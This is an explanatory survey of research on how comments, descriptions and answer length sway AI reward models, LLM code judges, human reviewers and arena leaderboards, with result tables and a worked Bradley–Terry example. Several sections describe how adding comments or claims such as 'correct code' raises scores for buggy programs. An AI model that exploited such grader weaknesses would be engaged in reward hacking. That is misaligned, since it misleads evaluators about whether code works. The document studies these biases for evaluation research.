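The grader was a small public reward model from the OpenAssistant project. In problem 308, a function should return the cubes of the numbers in a list, and the bug raises them to the fourth power instead:

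| Version | Tests | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (`x ** 3`), terse | Pass | −0.984 |
| Correct, commented | Pass | −0.893 |
| Buggy (`x ** 4`), terse | Fail | −1.131 |
| Buggy, commented | Fail | −0.955 |

The scale has no natural zero, so only the differences between these scores matter. The correct program scores higher than the buggy one when both have the same amount of commenting. But the comments add 0.176 to the buggy program's reward, more than the 0.147 gap between the two terse versions, so the commented buggy program scores higher than the terse correct one.

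The averages over all 353 problems are similar. Correctness raises the score of terse code by 0.158, and adding comments to a buggy program raises its score by 0.154. The two effects almost cancel, and the reward model preferred the terse correct program to the commented buggy one only 50.7% of the time, which is about chance. When the correct program had the comments and the buggy one was terse, it preferred the correct program 61.5% of the time.

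Even 61.5% is low, because the reward model preferred the correct program in 75.2% of the pairs when both programs had the same format. Comments raise the reward on average, so adding them to the correct program should have made the choice easier, yet the model made more mistakes. The effect of comments must therefore vary so much from problem to problem that it obscures much of the difference in reward between correct and buggy code. As a result, comments can greatly reduce the model's accuracy even if they raise the average reward only slightly.

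### The direction depends on the comment and the grader

It would be wrong to conclude that this reward model likes comments. Weon and Kang also tried other ways of adding them, and most lowered the reward. These are the average changes for correct programs:

| What the edit adds | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Docstring, comments within the code and a closing comment line (the main experiment) | +0.083 |
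| A single comment line below the function's first line | −0.227 |
| Comment above the function, docstring listing arguments and return value, comment before `return` | −0.159 |
| Comment at the end of every statement, no docstring | −1.150 |
| Docstring for the whole file and some blank lines, no comments | −0.340 |

The first and third edits are nearly the same by the usual measures. Programs with either edit average about 470 characters and 17 lines and contain a docstring and two comments, but one edit raises the reward and the other lowers it. So adding a docstring doesn't always raise the score, and you can't predict the effect from comment density. Commenting every statement lowers the reward about seven times as much as being correct raises it.

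The effect also depends on the version of the reward model. When Weon and Kang scored the same programs with a larger model from the same family, the comments from the main experiment lowered the reward by 0.335 for correct code and 0.245 for buggy code. They also repeated the main experiment with the smaller model on 146 problems from HumanEval, another set of short Python tasks. There, comments raised the reward by 1.24, about fifteen times as much as they did for correct code on MBPP, while correctness raised it by only 0.04.

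| Reward model and problems | Terse correct preferred to commented buggy | Commented correct preferred to terse buggy |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, MBPP | 50.7% | 61.5% |
| Larger model, MBPP | 68.3% | 46.2% |
| Smaller model, HumanEval | 1.4% | 98.0% |

On HumanEval, the smaller model almost always chose the commented program, whether or not it worked. An evaluator who relied on it there would mostly be measuring commenting style. On MBPP, the two models favored opposite styles, so no single correction for "comment bias" could be right for both.

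A higher reward for a commented program is an error only if an evaluator uses the reward to measure correctness, which is the use Weon and Kang tested.

### Descriptions placed outside the code

A remark that isn't part of the program can also sway a judge. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave judges pairs of answers from CodeJudgeBench, a benchmark in which one answer is known to be right and the other wrong. They left both answers unchanged and added a short description of each to the judge's prompt. The descriptions always credited the first answer with some special quality, such as being a "refined revision" of the second. The correct answer was sometimes first and sometimes second, so they could tell better judgment from a pull towards the first position.

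In code generation, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B was a weak judge even when the prompt didn't describe the answers' tone. It chose the first answer 61.0% of the time when that answer was correct and 55.7% of the time when it was wrong. When the prompt described the first answer's tone as confident and the second's as hesitant, those rates rose to 92.6% and 91.6%, so the judge was choosing almost entirely by the description.

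The description also made the judge look more reliable. Zhao and colleagues ran every comparison twice, and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B gave the same verdict both times in 58.6% of the code generation pairs without a description and 86.1% with the remark about tone. Repeating a judgment is a common way to check a judge, but here agreement rose because the judge repeated the same mistake.

Describing an answer as longer made the models less likely to choose it. When the prompt described the first answer as extended and highly detailed and the second as concise, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the first only about 29% of the time. For a GPT model, whose version the paper doesn't give, accuracy in code generation fell from 80.0% to 70.0% when the correct answer came first and was described as longer. Describing that answer as refined instead raised accuracy to 89.2%.

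These results don't contradict Moon and colleagues' finding that judges are more lenient towards longer programs, because Zhao and colleagues changed only the information about length that they gave the judge. They do suggest that judges don't consistently favor longer code. An evaluator whose prompt labels one answer as a revised version, or reveals which model wrote it, may change the result even if the code stays the same.

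The GPT results cover only pairs with the correct answer first, so a higher score could reflect either better judgment or a bias towards the first answer. Qwen3-4B, the third judge, gave a usable verdict in only 44% of cases. It often failed because it kept writing until it ran out of space, and the pairs it did judge may not be typical of the rest.

### Newer judges

Most of the graders in these experiments are old or small. Moon and colleagues used models from 2023 to early 2025, the reward models date from 2023, and the two Qwen judges have 3 and 4 billion parameters. Weon and Kang also gave their 1,412 MBPP programs to three newer judges, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, and asked them to rate each program's correctness from 0 to 100.

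They then tried to predict each grader's scores from nine surface features, including length, number of comments, comment density and the presence of a docstring. The table shows how much of the variation in scores a linear regression on these features explained, and how often each grader preferred the correct program in two sets of pairs. In the mixed set, the comments are in the correct program for half of the problems and in the buggy program for the other half. In the other set, shown in the last column, the correct program always has the comments.

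| Grader | Variation explained by surface features | Correct program preferred, mixed pairs | Correct program preferred, always commented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller reward model | 17.8% | 57.8% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 82.7% | 82.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 97.7% | 97.9% |

For the three Claude models, the surface features explained none of the variation. This is not conclusive on its own, because a regression over all the programs can miss an effect within each problem. For example, surface features explained only 2.3% of the variation in the larger reward model's scores, although comments clearly lowered them. The regression could also miss a small effect in a strong judge's scores. If the judge gave correct programs 95 and buggy ones 15, a two-point bonus for comments would account for about 0.06% of the variation.

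The last two columns are better evidence. A judge that favored commented code should choose the correct program more often when that program always has the comments. The reward model did, but the Claude models' figures changed by less than one percentage point. Haiku 4.5 is the most informative of the three because it made enough mistakes for comments to have a visible effect. The judges also rated as many as a fifth of the pairs equally, and even a slight preference for comments could have broken many of those ties.

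So a judge that reads comments doesn't necessarily reward them. But it isn't clear that the newer models differ because they are newer. They are also much larger than the reward models, and Weon and Kang asked them specifically about correctness, whereas a reward model gives a general score. All three newer models come from one company, and the comparison covers only the comment style used in the main experiment. None of the programs contained a claim such as "correct code" or a false description of the task, the comments that most affected Moon and colleagues' judges. The models also didn't write the comments themselves, whereas in normal use they do.

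The difficulty of the programs may matter most. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, describing the first answer as refined raised the GPT model's accuracy from 60.2% to 75.0% on hard code generation pairs, but only from 96.9% to 97.5% on easy ones. Describing it as highly detailed lowered accuracy by 14.5 points on the hard pairs and 7.8 on the easy ones. Such descriptions seem to sway judges mainly when they can't identify the right answer from the code. A short MBPP function with one altered operator is an easy case for a model like Opus 5, which chose correctly almost every time. Comments could still influence the same model in a program of several thousand lines, where it can't check every step.

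## Grading AI-written code with its own comments kept or removed

Unlike inserted comments, a model's own comments usually describe what the model was trying to do and come with the rest of its coding style. The two main tests of how they affect judges had conflicting results. Removing the comments made judges more accurate in a 2024 study and slightly less accurate in a 2025 one.

### Preference models that did worse with comments

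The 2024 test comes from Liu, Nguyen and colleagues' *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, which presents CodeFavor, a way of training small language models to choose the better of two programs. They used 660 pairs of short Python programs. In each pair, one program passes the tests and the other fails. The two models in the comment test have 12 and 7 billion parameters and answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which they chose the correct program. Guessing would score 50.

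| Model | Comments in training data | Tested without comments | Tested with comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo (12B) | No | 63.0 | 59.1 |
| Mistral Nemo (12B) | Yes | 55.8 | 52.1 |
| Mistral-7B | No | 59.5 | 53.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Yes | 63.2 | 60.5 |

Showing the comments lowered accuracy in all four rows. For the models trained without comments, Liu and colleagues report drops of 6.2% and 10.4%, but these are relative. The drops are 3.9 and 6.2 percentage points, or about 26 and 41 of the 660 pairs.

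Training with comments did not restore accuracy overall. Mistral Nemo fell almost to chance on correctness. Mistral-7B recovered on correctness, but its accuracy in choosing the more secure of two programs fell from 91.8% to 79.2%. The training data may be one reason. In most of the training pairs, a large Llama model had revised a smaller one's draft, and the revision counted as the better program. With the comments left in, a model could learn to rely more on the larger model's commenting style and less on the code.

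Liu and colleagues conjecture that language models may decorate faulty code with "good-looking" comments. They measured accuracy with and without comments but did not check whether the faulty programs had more comments or more persuasive ones, or whether the models' choices moved towards the commented program. Pan and colleagues found that models had little tendency to comment more on problems they fail, although a few comments could still be persuasive.

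The result is also hard to interpret because the correct program in each test pair was written by a person and the wrong one by a language model. If the AI-written programs had more comments, a model that rated commented code higher would make more mistakes, whatever the comments said. The comments might also have made it easier to tell which program came from an AI, and the models might have favored that program for this reason.

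### Judges that did slightly better with comments

In *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with twelve stronger judges, nearly all of which reason before answering. Each of the 1,011 pairs contains one correct and one wrong solution to a programming-contest problem, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges saw the code with its comments, the code without them, or the full response, including any text around the code. They judged every pair in both orders.

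| Judge | Code with comments | Code without comments | Full response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0 | 81.4 | 80.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78.0 | 79.3 | 79.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 73.9 | 74.4 | 75.5 |
| RM-R1-14B | 65.7 | 62.6 | 66.5 |
| Average of all twelve | 70.3 | 69.3 | 71.4 |

Jiang and colleagues report "a significant decline" in the judges' performance when comments are removed. The average decline is one percentage point, or about ten of the 1,011 pairs. Ten of the twelve judges did better with the comments, while Claude Sonnet 4 and QwQ-32B did better without them. The direction is fairly consistent, but a gap of this size could be chance for any single judge.

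The benefit of the full response came almost entirely from Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions, where the text surrounding the code raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 65.4%. The text made almost no difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash's solutions, and Claude's answers usually contained only code.

### How a comment can both inform and mislead

Suppose a model writes a function `mean` with the comment `# also handles empty lists`, but the function divides by the length of the list, which is zero when the list is empty. A judge that checks the comment against the code will find the bug sooner than it would have without the comment, while one that trusts the comment will accept the program.

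Comments can also show the judge which algorithm the author intended. On a difficult contest problem, the judge then doesn't have to work it out, and can reject a program that uses the wrong algorithm without tracing every line. But a comment can also make a mistaken approach seem deliberate. A similar effect occurs in program repair, where *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) found that comments generated from buggy code did not help models fix it and sometimes made them slightly worse at it.

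Comments can therefore give a judge useful information while also making it more lenient, and its accuracy may not reveal the leniency. For example, Moon and colleagues found that the comment "correct code" raised their larger LLaMA judge's accuracy from 66% to 71%, even though the judge accepted more than twice as many wrong programs.

CodeJudgeBench could not have detected such a shift, because its judge has to choose one program from each pair. If comments add two marks out of ten to both programs, the better one still scores higher and accuracy doesn't change. Comments affect the choice only when one program has more of them than the other. That may have been common in the CodeFavor test, which paired a human program with an AI program, but less so in CodeJudgeBench, where one model wrote both programs. So the two results can both be right. The studies also used very different judges,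 and neither tested whether the pairings or the judges explain the different results.

A judge can reject correct code or accept wrong code, and it is more informative to report these two errors separately. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) does this for six current models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, which judged short Python and Java programs. When the prompt asked only for a verdict, the models rejected 3.7% of the correct programs and accepted 1.0% of the wrong ones. When it also asked for an explanation and a corrected program, they rejected 5.9% of the correct programs and accepted 0.8% of the wrong ones. A change of prompt can thus make a judge reject more correct code while hardly changing how much wrong code it accepts.

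Incorrect labels can distort these rates. Farrag replicated *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), and with that study's labels, the models appeared to reject 20.3% of correct programs under the longer prompt. Some of those programs were actually faulty, and the released code for one of the benchmarks never ran its test assertions. Farrag did not vary comments, but if current judges accept only one wrong program in a hundred, comments can't be misleading them often on short tasks like these.

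### Accuracy on code from different models

Judges are more accurate on some models' code than on others'. In CodeJudgeBench, the twelve judges averaged 79.5% accuracy on pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 69.3% on those by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 62.1% on those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. This may be partly because some models' mistakes are harder to spot.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the gaps between judges also change from one model's code to another's. QwQ-32B was 2.4 points more accurate than RM-R1-32B on Gemini 2.5 Pro's code but 15.1 points more accurate on Claude's. Jiang and colleagues suggest that coding style or formatting may influence the judges. Comments don't seem to cause the large gap on Claude's code, which was still 15.1 points when they were removed. The gap could come from other aspects of style, or from the kinds of mistakes each model makes and each judge can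 catch.

### Whether judges favor their own code

If style affects AI judges, they might favor code that resembles their own. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had eleven models compare their own answers with those of seven other models. On MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more thorough tests, the models that wrote better code chose their own more often, mostly because it was correct. But when a large judge's own program failed the tests and the other model's passed, the judge still chose its own roughly 50% to 75% of the time.

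These cases are also unusually hard for the judge, since it couldn't solve the problem itself. To control for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same problem. If the judge picks that answer just as often, the cause is the difficulty of the problem rather than a preference for its own answers.

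Most of the apparent self-preference disappeared. On MBPP+, Llama-3.3-70B gave its own wrong programs an average 38.7% chance of being the better program, only 9.0 points more than it gave other models' wrong programs. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 25.8% and 10.3 points. Seven of the eleven judges still favored their own code by statistically significant margins of 1.0 to 10.3 points. The larger margins are based on few examples, such as 45 failed programs for Qwen2.5-72B.

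The remaining preference could come from style, including comments, or from the judge repeating the reasoning that led to its mistake. Some indirect evidence points to style. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge sets of story constraints chosen from a shared pool, so the items carried no trace of anyone's writing style. When the judges didn't know who had made the selection, their self-preference disappeared. Labels still had a strong effect, with judges giving higher scores to selections labeled as their own, regardless of who had made them. Measuring how much comments contribute would require an experiment in which judges grade their own code with its comments kept and removed.

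Judges may also prefer AI-written code in general. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) compared eight older models' verdicts with test results. Most judges did not overrate their own code more than other models' code, and GPT-4-turbo did so only slightly. But the judges overestimated the share of AI-written Java code that was correct by 32 to 42 percentage points on average, depending on which model wrote it, and underestimated the share for human code by 37 points.

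That contrast is weaker than it looks, because Crupi and colleagues kept only problems whose human solution passed the tests. Every human function was therefore correct, and any mistake about it counted as underestimation. A fairer comparison uses only correct programs. GPT-4-turbo accepted 53% of the human Java functions and 72% of all correct Java functions, so it did accept correct AI-written code more often. This gap may partly reflect difficulty, because the correct AI-written functions came only from problems the models could solve.

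### Removing comments from failed patches

*The effort halo*, an undated study by Faros AI, is the most direct test of whether a model gets undeserved credit for its own comments. The study uses a judge that reads a patch (a set of changes to a software project) and scores it from 0 to 1 against a checklist of requirements, without running it. Faros AI sells a service for comparing coding models and uses such a judge in its product, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the judge's bias can be measured and corrected.

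Faros AI compared the scores of seven models' failed patches on 217 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark based on real software projects. Scores differed between models even among patches that passed none of the tests. The model with the highest average, 0.86, had solved only 16% of the tasks, while one that had solved 33% scored lower. Models that scored higher than their ability would predict also tended to write more comments (correlation 0.50).

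Comments did not inflate the scores of failed patches. Removing the models' own comments changed the score by −0.006, adding neutral comments changed it by −0.009, and adding comments that claimed the patch was correct and complete changed it by +0.003. None of these changes was distinguishable from zero. Adding logging, error handling and comments together to 149 failed Python patches lowered the average score by 0.05, mainly because the checklist penalized changes outside the scope of the task.

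By contrast, such claims made judges more lenient in Moon and colleagues' experiments. The checklist may explain the difference, since it directs the judge to specific requirements. Faros AI edited only failed patches, so its experiment can't show whether comments help a judge recognize correct ones.

Faros AI attributes the differences in score to each model's overall way of structuring code, after ruling out other explanations it considered. Its main evidence is that the same model scored differently in different harnesses, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. Failed patches from Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.68 in one harness and 0.47 in another. But a harness can also affect how well the model understands the project and how close its failed patches come to working. Two patches that pass no tests can still differ in quality, so style is only one possible explanation.

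Independent work also finds that judges have consistent preferences, but these depend on the setting. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices of thirteen judges with those of developers on about 500 pairs of answers for each of three kinds of programming help. It used regression to estimate how much weight each group gave to qualities such as clarity and error handling. Compared with developers, the judges gave more weight to explanations of the code in chat and less weight to clarity in code completion and editing. In one editing example, the developer chose the version with more comments and the judges preferred the one with fewer.

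## How people judge commented code

Comments can influence people as well as automated graders, even though evaluators often treat human judgment as the standard those graders should match. Researchers have tested how well people understand code, asked them how readable it seems, and collected their votes on which of two models' answers is better. A comment can make code seem more readable without helping anyone understand it, so a result for one measure may not hold for the others.

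### Spotting mistakes with and without a comment

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether comments help people check AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if a condition is false. Each of 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, read a series of short functions, each with an assertion about its result. They had to assume the function was correct and decide whether the assertion was correct too.

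Each assertion had either no comment or one of four kinds. An exact comment described the whole assertion, an under-specified one left out a condition, an over-specified one added a condition, and an incorrect one did both. Each of the 26 functions had one correct and one faulty assertion, so the five comment options produced 260 combinations.

One function returns the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats, so [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] give [1]. The faulty assertion keeps both 1s from the first list, so it compares the result with [1, 1] and raises an error even though the function is right. Of the participants who saw the correct assertion, 92% accepted it, but only 10% of those who saw the faulty one rejected it.

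Across all functions, participants recognized 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the faulty ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

Even exact comments made no significant difference to accuracy compared with no comment, although Kaufman and colleagues had predicted that comments would help. Participants spent about 94 seconds on the task without a comment and 105 to 115 seconds with one.

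Under-specified comments may have made people less accurate. Accuracy was 54.3% with them and 62.7% with no comment, but with roughly 140 judgments in each condition, that gap could be chance. The difference between under-specified and exact comments was barely significant (p = 0.037), with no correction for multiple comparisons. The effect on confidence is clearer. Average confidence was 4.25 with under-specified comments and 3.99 with none, so incomplete comments seem to make people more confident without improving their accuracy.

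Comments might also make people more lenient, as they did some LLM judges. That would raise accuracy on correct assertions and lower it on faulty ones. Kaufman and colleagues found no such pattern, but they had only about 70 judgments for each combination of comment type and correctness. They could easily have missed shifts of 8 to 12 points, the size of GPT-4o's shifts when Moon and colleagues added the comment "correct code". The comments in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment also described the assertion without labeling it correct.

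In a follow-up, ten programmers thought aloud while judging five assertions each. In 31 of the 50 cases, they read the docstring or comment first and then checked the code against it. Reading in this order would let the comment influence what they expected to find in the code. However, all the comments in the follow-up were exact, so it can't show what happens when a comment is misleading. A one-line assertion is also easier to describe completely than a whole program.

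### Seeming readable and being understood

Comments may still make code feel easier to read. In 2016, Jürgen Börstler and Barbara Paech gave 104 students Java code of 22 to 54 lines. They asked how readable it was and tested comprehension by removing some lines for the students to fill in. Chin and Holmes (2026), in *Put The "Code" Back In "Code Comprehension Study"*, report that comments improved the readability ratings but not comprehension, though a summary table in their paper lists no effect on either. According to Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, the ratings improved regardless of the comments' quality.

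A later replication with 106 participants found the reverse, that comments improved comprehension but not readability. In a partial replication with 277 students and developers, participants thought the comments were helpful but did not understand the code any better. It is plausible that comments improve people's impression of code more than their understanding of it, but the evidence is mixed.

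Some automatic measures rate code as more readable when it has more comments. *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering* (2026) defines readable code by high comment density, well-established naming conventions and simple branching, so even a useless comment counts in the code's favor.

The length of the code may explain some of the conflicting results. Chin and Holmes analyzed 604,000 functions from 49 large open-source projects in five languages. They didn't test readers, but assumed that someone had understood the code because developers had written, reviewed and maintained it. Functions with comments were typically longer, more complex and harder to read by the usual measures, which rise strongly with length.

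Commented functions tend to be longer than uncommented ones, so comparing the two without matching them for length would largely mean comparing long functions with short ones. Comments could then appear to make code harder to understand, even if programmers had only added them where the code was already hard. Most experiments avoid this by using short snippets of similar length, but their results may not apply to long functions.

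A comment from an AI model may be a weaker sign of difficult code than a comment from a person. Pan and colleagues found that models had little tendency to comment more on the problems they failed.

Comments can also affect whether programmers use a piece of code. Li, Treude and Turel asked 173 programmers to solve a JavaScript problem alone and then gave them an AI-written solution, which had comments for only some participants. The researchers measured adoption by how closely each final answer resembled the AI's solution. Comments increased adoption, whatever the programmer's expertise. Comments may have helped participants see which parts of the solution to use, and participants could run their code against ten tests, so the result doesn't show that comments misled anyone.

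### How votes become ratings

Public rankings of AI models often use votes. On a site such as Chatbot Arena, a visitor asks a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model turns these votes into ratings by giving each AI model a strength, β. The predicted chance that model A's answer beats model B's is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

where e is about 2.718. Equal strengths give 50%, and the chance rises as A's strength exceeds B's. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes. Leaderboards often multiply them by about 174 to get ratings in which a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of votes.

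If people tend to choose longer answers, a model can gain rating points by writing more. Style control adds a term for this:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γz))

z = (length of A's answer − length of B's answer) / (length of A's answer + length of B's answer)

Here z is the difference in length between the two answers divided by their total length. A difference of 20 tokens therefore gives a z of 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. The style coefficient, γ, measures how strongly z affects votes, and the computer estimates it together with the models' strengths.

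Suppose people cast 400 votes between models A and B:

| Length of A's answer | Votes | Share won by A |
|---|---|---|
| Three times B's (z = 0.5) | 300 | 75% |
| Same as B's (z = 0) | 100 | 60% |
| All votes | 400 | 71.25% |

Without style control, A's lead in strength is ln(0.7125/0.2875) = 0.91, or 158 rating points. With style control, the lead is A's log-odds of winning when the answers are equally long, which is ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41, or 70 points. The style term accounts for the rest. When A's answer is three times as long, its odds of winning are 3 to 1, so ln 3 = 0.41 + 0.5γ and γ is about 1.39. More than half of A's original lead was associated with length.

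The calculation doesn't separate padding from useful length. If A's longer answers won because they explained something important, style control would remove credit that A deserved. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang), which introduced the method there, acknowledges this problem. Its example is step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. Useful comments can do the same for code.

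LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) controlled for length and for headers, lists and bold text in Markdown, the simple markup that chatbots use. These controls changed the ranking noticeably. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features.

### Copilot Arena

Style control made much less difference in a ranking based entirely on code. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ranked ten models using 11,604 votes from 1,642 people. It collected the votes through its own extension for a popular code editor, which shows programmers two suggestions for the code they are writing, one above the other. Accepting a suggestion counts as a vote for the model that wrote it.

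When Chi and colleagues controlled for the length of the suggestion and the model's response time, a few models in the middle of the table swapped places, but the broad tiers stayed the same. The strength of DeepSeek Coder, the top model, rose from 0.07 to 0.08, and GPT-4o-mini stayed at the bottom with −0.15.

Length still affected the votes, with a coefficient of 0.21 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.32). That is large compared with the total spread of 0.23 between the best and worst models. The tiers hardly moved, most likely because no model's suggestions were consistently much longer than the others', so the effect of length on individual votes didn't favor any one model overall.

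Position had a much stronger effect, with people choosing the upper suggestion 86% of the time. The models' positions were random, so this doesn't favor any model, but it leaves less room for quality or style to affect the vote. The models' strengths imply that the best would beat the worst only about 55% of the time. Any effect of comments would also be hard to see in these votes.

### RSI Arena

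In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used votes to compare chatbots trained by AI agents. Ten agents each started from the same NVIDIA base model. In Stage 1, visitors compared the resulting chatbots with each other and with NVIDIA's own trained version. In Stage 2, each agent used the votes on its chatbot to improve it, and people voted again.

In Stage 1 votes that picked a winner between answers of different lengths, the longer answer won 72% of the time. It won 57% of the time when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the shorter answer, and 81% of the time when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

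In Stage 1, style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, reduced one of the largest rating gaps from 386 points to 207. Without it, NVIDIA's version had a rating of 1,182 and the chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had 796. With it, the ratings were 1,094 and 887. NVIDIA's expected share of votes between the two fell from about 90% to 77%.

The DeepSeek agent's chatbot had given very short answers, with a median of 61 tokens. In Stage 2 the median was 508, and the gap between it and NVIDIA's version was only 35 points even with style control. If style control had fully removed the effect of length, longer answers alone could not have narrowed the gap. The new answers may have been more useful as well as longer, or style control may not have fully corrected for how much people dislike very short answers.

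Huang and colleagues estimated the style coefficients separately for each stage and compared them with Arena's published values from 2024:

| Feature | RSI Arena, Stage 1 | RSI Arena, Stage 2 | Arena, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 0.169 | 0.394 | 0.249 |
| List items | 0.294 | 0.222 | 0.031 |
| Headers | −0.007 | 0.117 | 0.024 |
| Bold text | 0.223 | −0.007 | 0.019 |

Each coefficient applies to a difference of one standard deviation between the two answers. If two chatbots were equally strong, the one whose answer was longer by that much would see its chance of winning rise from 50% to 54% in Stage 1 and to 60% in Stage 2. Bold text seemed to help in Stage 1 but had no effect in Stage 2.

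These estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for length in Stage 1 runs from −0.036 to 0.370, which includes zero and overlaps with the Stage 2 interval. Long answers also tend to have more lists and bold text, so their effects are hard to separate in the regression. An evaluator therefore shouldn't apply a style coefficient from one set of votes to another, especially from general chat to code. Only 8% of the Stage 1 questions that the researchers could categorize were about coding.

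### Code comments and the # sign

None of these rankings controls for code comments as a separate style feature. Copilot Arena controls for length and response time, and RSI Arena for length, headers, lists and bold text. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes controls for length, Markdown formatting and loading time. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds controls for the number of emojis and the emotional tone of the answer. For Copilot Arena, Chi and colleagues removed comments when they measured how similar two suggestions were, but not when they calculated the ratings.

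The software could count Python comments as Markdown headers, because both start with #. If it counted headers without first removing the code, a Python program with ten comments like `# Add up the values` would appear to have ten headers. Style control would then partly correct for comments in Python but not in JavaScript, where they start with two slashes.

RSI Arena avoids this by removing code blocks before counting headers, lists and bold text. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe the same formatting features for Chatbot Arena but don't say how they treat code blocks.

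Comments can still affect the calculation through length. The bare `mean` function from the opening example has 16 tokens, and the version with one comment has 24, so z is 8/40, or 0.2. Eight extra tokens of ordinary text would give the same value. If voters like comments more than other text of the same length, style control won't remove that advantage from the rating of a model that comments heavily. If voters find the comments annoying, the control may subtract points for length that the model never gained.

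### What votes can show about comments

To test whether people prefer answers with more comments, an arena could add the difference in comment density to its regression on votes, as it does for length. The result would be only a correlation, because models that comment more may also write clearer code or better explanations.

Testing whether people prefer commented code would also take many votes on code. If people chose the commented answer 55% of the time, a simple comparison would need about 780 votes to have an 80% chance of detecting the preference. The Stage 1 ratings in RSI Arena used 795 votes, of which perhaps 60 were about coding. Copilot Arena has enough votes, but its users strongly prefer the upper suggestion, which makes small effects harder to detect.

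A vote for commented code is misleading only if someone takes it as evidence that the code is correct. Comments matter less when people vote on the result of running the code. In WebDev Arena, according to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, visitors compare the websites produced by each model's code, where comments don't normally appear.

A more direct approach is to show people two versions of a program that differ mainly in their comments. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, collected 765 such pairs of Python snippets. They started with lightly commented code, had a language model write a heavily commented version, and checked the results by hand. Three experts rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer the first snippet) to 5 (strongly prefer the second).

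The experts sometimes disagreed sharply. For one pair of functions that compute Fibonacci numbers, where the second was heavily commented, one expert gave a 5 and the other two gave a 1. A single estimate of how much people like comments would hide such differences. In a separate survey, 25 software engineers said that how much commenting matters depends on the project's or company's requirements.

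Mokhova and colleagues told the experts which snippet had more comments, and both snippets were meant to work. The experts' ratings therefore measure conscious preference, not whether comments lead people to choose faulty code. Kaufman and colleagues came closer to testing that, but they used single assertions rather than whole programs. Neither these experiments nor the vote-based rankings measure how often people choose a broken program over a working one because the broken one has comments.

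## Comments and names in the code a benchmark asks a model to read

When a benchmark asks a model to repair, translate or describe existing code, or to predict its output, the comments in that code may contain part of the answer. This Python function is adapted from a Java example in *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing*:

```python
def show_new_devices(queue, screen):
    """Add the queued devices to the list and refresh the screen."""
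    for device in sorted(queue):
        screen.add(device)
    queue.clear()
```

The bug is that the function never refreshes the screen. Only the docstring in these lines shows that it should, so a model given the docstring just has to detect that one of the two actions it describes is missing from the code.

The docstring gives a model an unfair advantage if someone wrote it while looking at the corrected function, because it then leaks part of the answer. If a programmer wrote it before anyone found the bug, the advantage is fair, because a person repairing the code would have the docstring too.

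### Comments written from the corrected code

In the bug-fixing study, GPT-3.5 wrote comments after seeing only the corrected code, and the researchers placed them above both the corrected and buggy versions. The researchers had collected about 116,000 pairs of buggy and corrected Java methods from GitHub. Only about a fifth had comments by developers, and many of those were poor, so the researchers replaced them all with GPT-3.5's. For each method, GPT-3.5 wrote five sentences covering what the method does, why it exists, how it works, how to use it, and what should be true before or after it runs.

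They then trained two small models, CodeT5+ (220 million parameters) and DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion), with and without the comments. The table shows how often each model's fix exactly matched the developer's on 11,637 test methods.

| Model | Comments in training | Tested without comments | Tested with comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | No | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| CodeT5+ | Yes | 2.8% | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | No | 5.6% | 7.9% |
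| DeepSeek-Coder | Yes | 5.1% | 12.8% |

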